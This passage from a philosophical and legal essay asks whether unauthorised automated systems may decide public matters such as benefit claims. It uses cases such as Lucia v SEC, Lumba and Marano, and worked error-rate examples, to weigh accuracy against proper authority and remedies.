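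The duty to leave a criminal verdict to the jury is also nearly absolute. In 1972 Edward Caley-Knowles admitted at his trial that he had punched a man twice in the face on a train. He had no defence in law, so the judge told the jurors that he was taking the matter out of their hands, and their foreman said "Guilty" without the jury leaving the room. In *Caley-Knowles, R v* (2006), the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction and that of a man who had damaged a town hall roof in protest. The court agreed that neither man had any defence, but the trial judges had decided the verdicts themselves instead of leaving them to the juries.

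The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), after a trial judge had given the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt. Even if an appeal court was sure that a properly instructed jury would have convicted Sullivan, the Constitution required an actual jury to find him guilty.

One reason to treat verdicts this way is that jurors can acquit a defendant who is guilty under the law and the evidence, so proof of guilt does not establish what a jury would have decided. English judges have noted that the public has welcomed some of these acquittals. Only the jury's power to acquit is protected, since a Canadian judge may order an acquittal when the evidence is too weak but may never order a conviction.

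Courts differ over how much a judge may take from the jury. The English Court of Appeal said that it would still uphold the conviction of a man named Kelleher, who had beheaded a statue of Margaret Thatcher. His judge had told the jurors that only a guilty verdict was possible, but they had retired and returned the verdict themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada was stricter in *R. v. Krieger* (2006). A judge had ordered jurors to convict a sick man of growing cannabis, and had refused to excuse two who objected on grounds of religion or conscience. The jury was out for ten hours, but the Supreme Court held that the verdict was the jury's "only in form" and ordered a new trial.

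Deciding a benefit claim is much closer to the pro tanto end. The claimant mainly wants the money she is legally owed, and officials are there largely to see that she gets it. If another decider would pay the right people more often, that counts in its favour.

### When a good enough end overrides the objection

Lazar argues that a good enough end can override the objection to unauthorised power, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable. Suppose a flood closes a benefits office for a month. The department has a program that nobody has authorised to decide claims, and uses it to pay families who would otherwise go hungry. This seems justified if no official could have reached the files, but it is not justified if officials in the next county could have handled the claims by telephone, even if they would have paid exactly the same families.

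"Comparably valuable" need not mean equally valuable. If a department could prevent 300 errors by replacing its officials, or 250 by giving them better advice, it may have to choose the second option.

Lazar thinks a complaint remains after a justified override, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a pie helps explain it. A starving man may eat a pie that you left to cool on your window sill, but he should apologise, and pay you if he can. Thomson says that he has permissibly infringed your right. Philosophers called specificationists answer that rights have exceptions built in, so you never had a right to keep the pie from a starving man. On their view, claimants had no right to an official's decision during the flood, and have nothing to complain about. Thomson's view seems to fit better, because a woman whose claim the program refused could reasonably expect an official to look at it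 once the office reopened.

Someone also has to judge whether the end is good enough, and that judgment may belong to a particular agent. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, discusses the contact-tracing phone apps used during the COVID-19 pandemic. A central database would have helped public health workers trace contacts but would have given people less privacy. Google and Apple, whose software the apps needed, chose a decentralised design that could not support manual tracing. Lazar sets aside whether they weighed privacy and health correctly, and objects that the choice belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. By the same reasoning, a supplier's calculation that fewer people would suffer mistakes does not entitle it to switch its program from advising to deciding. If a statute gives the decisions to officials, such a calculation does not entitle the department to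 make the switch either, except perhaps in an emergency. It does give the department a reason to ask the legislature to change the law.

### Ten thousand benefit claims

Suppose a department decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its officials get 8 per cent wrong, or 800 claims, and a computer system would get 5 per cent wrong, or 500. Keeping the officials therefore means 300 more errors a year. Some of the people affected will miss their rent, and they have a complaint too. Huq and Coglianese would count this difference in the system's favour. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a public agency must be accurate, but must also act lawfully, give reasons and accept review.

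The figures depend on someone having marked the answers reliably. Lazar thinks a patient can reasonably prefer a more effective treatment to one that doctors can explain, because researchers can test treatments in trials, the patient has grounds to trust her doctor, and both want her to recover. Benefit claims meet these conditions only partly. Auditors can check a claimant's income against her payslips, but they may disagree about whether she had good cause to miss an appointment. The department also saves money whenever it refuses someone.

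The system's errors may fall on different people from the officials' errors. Suppose the system corrects 500 of the officials' 800 errors, repeats the other 300 and adds 200 of its own. Each of those 200 claimants can say that an official would have got her claim right. The department can reply that nobody knew in advance who they would be, and that everyone's risk of an error fell from 8 to 5 per cent. That reply is good only if the risk is spread evenly. If 1,000 of the claimants are casual workers with irregular pay, the system might get 200 of their claims wrong and only 300 of the other 9,000. The casual workers' risk would then rise from 8 to 20 per cent, and everyone else would benefit from a change that made them worse off. Something like this happened under Robodebt, whose errors, according to Lazar, fell disproportionately on the people least able to bear them.

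Engineers may also have several models to choose from, each of which gets 5 per cent of claims wrong, but for different claimants. Lazar warns that they may pick one arbitrarily. Since the choice determines who bears the errors, whoever has the right to decide that should choose the model.

The kind of error also matters. Suppose the officials' 800 errors are 200 wrong refusals and 600 wrong grants, while the system's 500 are 350 wrong refusals and 150 wrong grants. If a wrong refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrong grant, the officials' errors cause 200*w* + 600 units of harm and the system's cause 350*w* + 150. The system causes less harm only if *w* is below 3. If *w* is 5, the officials' total is 1,600 and the system's is 1,900, so the system causes more harm even though it is right more often. The legislature or the department has to choose *w*, because it can't be determined by testing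 accuracy.

If the system made 780 errors instead of 500, the gap would be only 20 claims. Even if officials and the system were equally accurate, two separate samples of 10,000 claims would differ by at least 20 errors more often than not. A real gap of 20 would still matter to the people affected, but a little extra training for officials would probably close it. Lazar's condition about less objectionable means would then rule out the override.

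### Four ways to avoid the conflict

The table compares four arrangements that might remove the objection to unauthorised power rather than outweigh it. It uses the original error rates and some further assumptions explained below.

| Arrangement | Errors in 10,000 claims | Does the decider have public authority? | Does a person answer for each decision? | Does the claimant choose the decider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
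| System advises, official decides | 550 | Yes | Yes, if the official really decides | No |
| System decides, person hears appeals | 360 | Only if a statute allows it | Only where someone appeals | No |
| Claimant chooses official or system | 620 | Only if a statute allows it | Only where she chooses the official | Yes |
| Legislature authorises the system | 500 | Yes, though some dispute it | No | No |

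*The system advises and the official decides.* *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) recommends that algorithms assist political decision-makers and not replace them, because the final decision in a democracy rests with the people. A benefits official is not the people, but a statute gives her the decision, and this arrangement leaves it with her. The figure of 550 errors assumes that officials sometimes reject good advice. If they always followed the system's advice, they would make 500, so a manager who wants the lowest error rate has a reason to discourage disagreement, and officials may end up approving whatever the system recommends. They could make fewer than 500 errors by catching the system's mistakes, but the experiments on human reviewers give little reason to count on that. At 20 minutes a claim, the arrangement also takes about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two people.

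*The system decides and a person hears appeals.* In an example from *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Magistrate Smith is entitled to set someone's bail conditions and Joe is not. Joe would still not be entitled to set them if his decisions could be appealed to Magistrate Smith. Likewise, unless a statute gives the system authority to decide, its first decisions lack authority even if they can be appealed to a person.

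Suppose that half of the 350 people whom the system wrongly refuses appeal, that four in five of those appeals succeed, and that the appeals produce no new mistakes. Appeals then correct 140 errors and leave 360. At the same rates, appeals would have reduced the officials' errors from 800 to 720, and the system would do less harm than the officials as long as *w* was below 5. But the other 175 people never appeal, so no person considers their claims, and nobody appeals against a wrong grant.

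A department could instead let the system grant claims and send every refusal it proposes to an official. If the system proposed 3,000 refusals, officials would handle less than a third of the claims, and a person would still make every decision to refuse. The officials might become too suspicious, though, because they would see only claims that the system had proposed refusing.

*The claimant chooses the decider.* This respects her preference, and if the duty to provide a human decider is owed to her, she can waive it. She cannot waive the public's claim to determine who governs, so a statute still has to offer her the choice. If 4,000 claimants choose officials and the two groups' claims are equally difficult, the officials will make 320 errors and the system will make 300 among the other 6,000. People with false claims would probably choose the officials, who make four times as many wrong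 grants as the system. The choice is also hardly free if an official takes twelve weeks and the system takes a day.

*The legislature authorises the system openly.* This keeps the full gain in accuracy and lets the public reverse the decision to adopt the system. But no one answers for each refusal or appreciates what it means to the claimant. Engin and colleagues also deny that a statute is enough for the core decisions they consider non-delegable, because they regard authorisation as a relationship between human beings. A defender could answer that legislators are identifiable people who can be voted out, but that makes them answerable for adopting the system, not for refusing a particular claimant. Engin and colleagues accept that the strongest objection to their position is that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest.

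They also hold that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from contesting it later. The statute should therefore expire unless the legislature renews it, and major updates should need fresh approval. Requiring approval also has a downside, because it delays improvements. If a new version would make 450 errors a year instead of 500, a twelve-month wait for approval means 50 more wrong decisions.

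For ordinary benefit claims, a statute could authorise the system to grant claims but require an official to make any decision to refuse one. The system would then have public authority, and every unsuccessful claimant would get a human decision. However, some claims would be wrongly granted, and officials would have to spend time on the refusals.

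## What is owed when the wrong agent has decided

If a department uses the system before the legislature has authorised it, the wrong agent decides all 10,000 claims, including the 9,500 it gets right. The department owes ordinary remedies, such as back payments, for the 500 errors. It is less obvious what it owes a claimant whom the system correctly refused.

It is hard to settle what is owed partly because several parties can have a complaint. If the clerk refuses Marsh parole, and the board would have refused him too, Marsh can still complain that the board never answered him, and the public can complain that someone used its power without permission. The board can also complain that the clerk made a decision the legislature had assigned to the board.

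Marsh can waive his own claim to a fresh decision, but he can't waive the public's complaint. The board can't waive it either, because it holds its power on the public's behalf, so it must still stop the clerk from making such decisions again. Ms B was both the person affected and the person entitled to decide, so if someone else had wrongly decided for her, whether to forgive it would have been largely up to her.

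### Void and voidable decisions

A void decision never had any legal effect, while a voidable one has effect until a court sets it aside. In Hohfeld's terms, the clerk had no power to change Marsh's legal position, which suggests that the ruling is void.

Treating a decision as void can undo a great deal that depended on it. Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape were quashed decades later because the order detaining him was invalid. If the clerk had released Marsh and the release was void, the police could return him to prison years later, even though he only left when the gate opened. If the release is only voidable, a court can weigh such effects before deciding whether to set it aside.

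American judges disagree about whether a court may let the decisions of an improperly appointed federal official stand. According to a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, Judge Aileen Cannon applied an absolute rule that courts must invalidate everything such an official has done. The post objects that she disregarded *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had wrongly appointed four election commissioners but let the commission's past acts stand. The absolute rule confuses whether an official had the power to decide with what a court should do about the decision years later.

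### A new hearing before a different judge

Raymond Lucia marketed a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American securities law, accused him of misleading clients with slideshows. It assigned the case to Cameron Elliot, one of the administrative law judges who hear cases within the agency. After nine days of testimony and argument, Elliot ruled against Lucia, imposed penalties of $300,000 and barred him from the investment industry for life.

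Under the US Constitution, only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint an "officer of the United States". The Commission counts as the head of a department, but it had left the choice of judges to its staff. Lucia learned this only when the enforcement staff described the system in an affidavit. The Commission argued that Elliot was an employee rather than an officer, so staff could appoint him.

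In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucia et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the majority held that the administrative law judge who heard Lucia's case was an officer of the United States and had not been properly appointed. He was an officer because he held a permanent post created by statute, took testimony, ruled on evidence and could punish people who disrupted a hearing. His decisions also became final if the Commission chose not to review them. The Court ordered a new hearing without asking whether he had judged Lucia correctly, even though the Commission had already considered Lucia's appeal. The Commission accepted its judges' views on which witnesses to believe unless there was overwhelming evidence against them, so its review could not replace a hearing before a properly appointed judge.

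The Court added that Elliot could not hold the new hearing, even if the Commission had by then appointed him properly. Justice Kagan wrote that he could not be expected to approach the case as if he had never decided it. Justice Breyer disagreed, pointing out that when an appeal court orders a new trial, the same judge usually conducts it, and that nothing in the ruling criticised Elliot's work. Kagan thought the lack of criticism made matters worse, because Elliot would have no reason to think he had made a mistake about Lucia and would probably reach the same conclusions. She also wanted people to have a reason to challenge defective appointments, and few would bother if winning only got them another hearing before the same judge.

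Once properly appointed, Elliot would have been entitled to decide the case, so a duty about who decides would no longer exclude him. Kagan's first reason concerns how the case is decided, since it is about the judge having an open mind. Her second protects the public, which relies on people like Lucia to expose defects in appointments. Neither reason is absolute, since Kagan thought the rule of necessity would presumably let an improperly appointed Commission hear the case if nobody else could.

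### Leaving the decision in place

The de facto officer doctrine treats the acts of someone who appears to hold an office as valid, even if a defect in the appointment is discovered later. In *Ball v. United States* (1891), a judge standing in for a sick colleague continued to sit after the colleague died. He sentenced Ball, who objected to the judge's authority only afterwards, and the Supreme Court rejected the objection. Without a doctrine like this, anyone who lost a case could search for a flaw in the judge's appointment years later, and people could not safely rely on official acts.

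The doctrine has less force against someone who objects in time. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had appealed his drug convictions to a three-judge panel. The transport department's chief lawyer had improperly appointed two of the judges, and the appellant raised this with the panel. The Court unanimously gave him a new appeal hearing, noting that the defect affected only seven to ten pending cases. It left open whether the government could have defended the result by showing that the defect made no difference.

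People can fairly be expected to object promptly only if they could have known about the defect. Lucia learned how the Commission chose its judges from a document his opponents filed, and a benefit claimant may never learn that a computer program refused her claim. Any deadline for objecting should therefore run from when the authority tells her.

The doctrine might not strictly cover the clerk, who never appeared to be a board member, or a program, which holds no office. But its purpose still supports letting Marsh's release stand if he relied on the order when he rented a flat and started a job.

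### Approval after the event

Later approval can validate an act if the person approving it could have authorised it beforehand. Ruth can adopt her agent's overspending on diesel, but the dock board could not validate suspensions that it had no power to delegate. The scope of the approval also matters. In 2017, while Lucia's case was in the courts, the SEC ratified its judges' appointments. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the ratification was valid. Even if it was, the judge had not been properly appointed when he heard Lucia's witnesses.

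The parole board would have to decide Marsh's application itself, but it has a motive to simply confirm the clerk's ruling, because reopening the case takes time and is embarrassing. Authorities often defend a decision once someone challenges it, as Ramat Gan did over its non-existent circular. To guard against this, board members should read Marsh's file and form a view before they see the clerk's reasons.

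### When the outcome would have been the same

In April 2006 the British government admitted that it had released 1,013 foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. It then secretly adopted a near-total ban on releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, while its published policy still presumed in favour of release. Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty were among those it detained under the secret policy.

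In *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Secretary had the legal power to detain two men but used it unlawfully, so the fault was in how the decision was made rather than who made it. The UK Supreme Court found that officials applying a lawful policy would inevitably have detained the men too. It nevertheless held, by six votes to three, that the government was liable for false imprisonment, which means detaining someone without lawful authority. Lord Dyson reasoned that the unlawful use of a power does not justify a detention, even if the power could have been used lawfully. Each man received only £1 in damages because the error had caused him no loss.

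According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the judges also split six to three on the £1, with three favouring a larger award to mark the importance of the right. Dyson thought this would create too much uncertainty, and that a formal declaration and nominal damages were enough. He also disapproved of an earlier £500 award to a man whom the police had held for over two hours after missing a required review, although they would have held him even if they had done the review on time.

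The government's lawyers had suggested limiting liability to cases where nobody had any authority to detain. The court refused, so the same approach seems to apply whether the fault concerns who decided or how. Dyson also discussed a case with elements of both. A constable used his own emergency power to remove a child when he should have left the council to carry out a court order. His force was liable even though he had the power.

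Lucia got a new hearing and Lumba got £1 in damages, but the different remedies may have little to do with whether the fault lay in who decided or in how they decided. Lucia's lifetime ban was still in force, so another judge could reconsider it. Mighty was out on bail and Lumba had left the country, so their detention was over and nobody could decide again whether to impose it.

A court that awards nominal damages also assumes that it can tell what the right decider would have done. That is easier when a policy leaves little choice than when three board members have to argue about a risk. If the answer is uncertain, the authority should have to prove that the outcome would have been the same, because the authority caused the uncertainty.

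An apology may be worth more to Marsh than £1, provided it names the right fault, for example "We are sorry that nobody on the board considered your application" rather than "We are sorry for any inconvenience."

### Thousands of automated decisions

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, faced this problem on a very large scale. Its computers sent out notices to file tax returns, but the law required a notice from "an officer of the Board". Without a valid notice, a taxpayer could not owe a penalty for filing late. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man whose late-filing penalties included one of £574,422. HMRC had records of sending a notice, but no evidence that any officer had authorised it. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that officers must have programmed the computers to send it, and dismissed his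 appeal. On further appeal, the Upper Tribunal found too little evidence for that inference, and would have ruled for him if the law had not changed.

Parliament had meanwhile passed *Finance Act 2020, Section 103* (2020), and Marano lost the case. The section lets HMRC do anything a tax officer may do, by computer or otherwise, and treats this as always having been the law. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020), the minister, Jesse Norman, said the change protected over £100 billion in tax already collected.

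Parliament could have authorised the computers from the start, so it was well placed to approve their work later. The approval is also easier to accept for these penalties than for most decisions, because statute fixed the amounts and imposing them took little judgment. But section 103 is not limited to mechanical tasks, and the MP Alison Thewliss asked what would protect businesses if HMRC automated discretionary decisions. The Court of Appeal remarked that the section was not meant to authorise artificial intelligence, but it did not have to decide whether a process with no human involvement would be lawful.

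The section spares taxpayers who had already won on this ground before 11 March 2020. Marano had appealed by then but had not won. Under the approach in *Ryder*, his timely challenge would have counted in his favour. Parliament's approval answers the public's complaint, but it gives people less reason to expose the next defect. Sparing everyone who had already raised the point would have preserved more of that incentive but cost more revenue.

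If the legislature does not step in, the benefits department has to choose which of its 10,000 claims to redo. Suppose, as before, that the system refused 3,000 claims, 350 of them wrongly, and wrongly granted 150 others, and that officials take 20 minutes per claim. When officials redo the refusals, they correct four in five of the wrong ones, but they also grant about 21 in every 100 claims that they should refuse, as they usually do. If claimants have to ask for a new decision, half of those wrongly refused do so, as do a tenth of those rightly refused.

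| What officials redo | Claims | Hours | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 350 | 150 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 3,333 | 200 | 600 |
| All refusals | 3,000 | 1,000 | 70 | 718 |
| Contested refusals | 440 | 147 | 210 | 207 |

Redoing every decision is hard to defend. It would take benefits from 130 people who are entitled to them, and few of the 7,000 successful claimants would want a fresh decision. Redoing all the refusals would give an official decision to everyone likely to want one, but it would add 568 wrong grants while correcting 280 wrong refusals. Judged by results alone, that is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is more than about twice as bad as a wrong grant.

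Redoing only the contested refusals leaves the fewest errors, because people with good claims are more likely to contest. But no official would consider the other 2,560 refusals. That is acceptable if those claimants chose not to ask, but they can choose only if they know what happened. The department should write to all 3,000 claimants, tell them that no official considered their claims, and let them get a new decision by ticking a box. For more serious decisions, such as refusing parole, officials should redo every refusal without waiting for a request, because the people least able to contest a decision may also have the most to lose.

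Courts have tended to help people still contesting their cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Holds That SEC Administrative Law Judges Are “Officers”* (2018) counted over 100 cases pending before the SEC that involved its judges. Reopening those is manageable, but reopening every case the judges had ever decided would be much harder.

None of these options addresses the public's complaint. To do that, the department has to disclose what it did and either stop using the system or ask the legislature to authorise it.

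Leaving favourable decisions alone is also harder when one person's gain is another's loss. If an unauthorised program allocated 100 council flats, every family that got one kept another family waiting. The council could let the tenants stay, since they have given up their old homes, and have an official reconsider the families who missed out. The families she would have placed higher could then have the next vacant flats.
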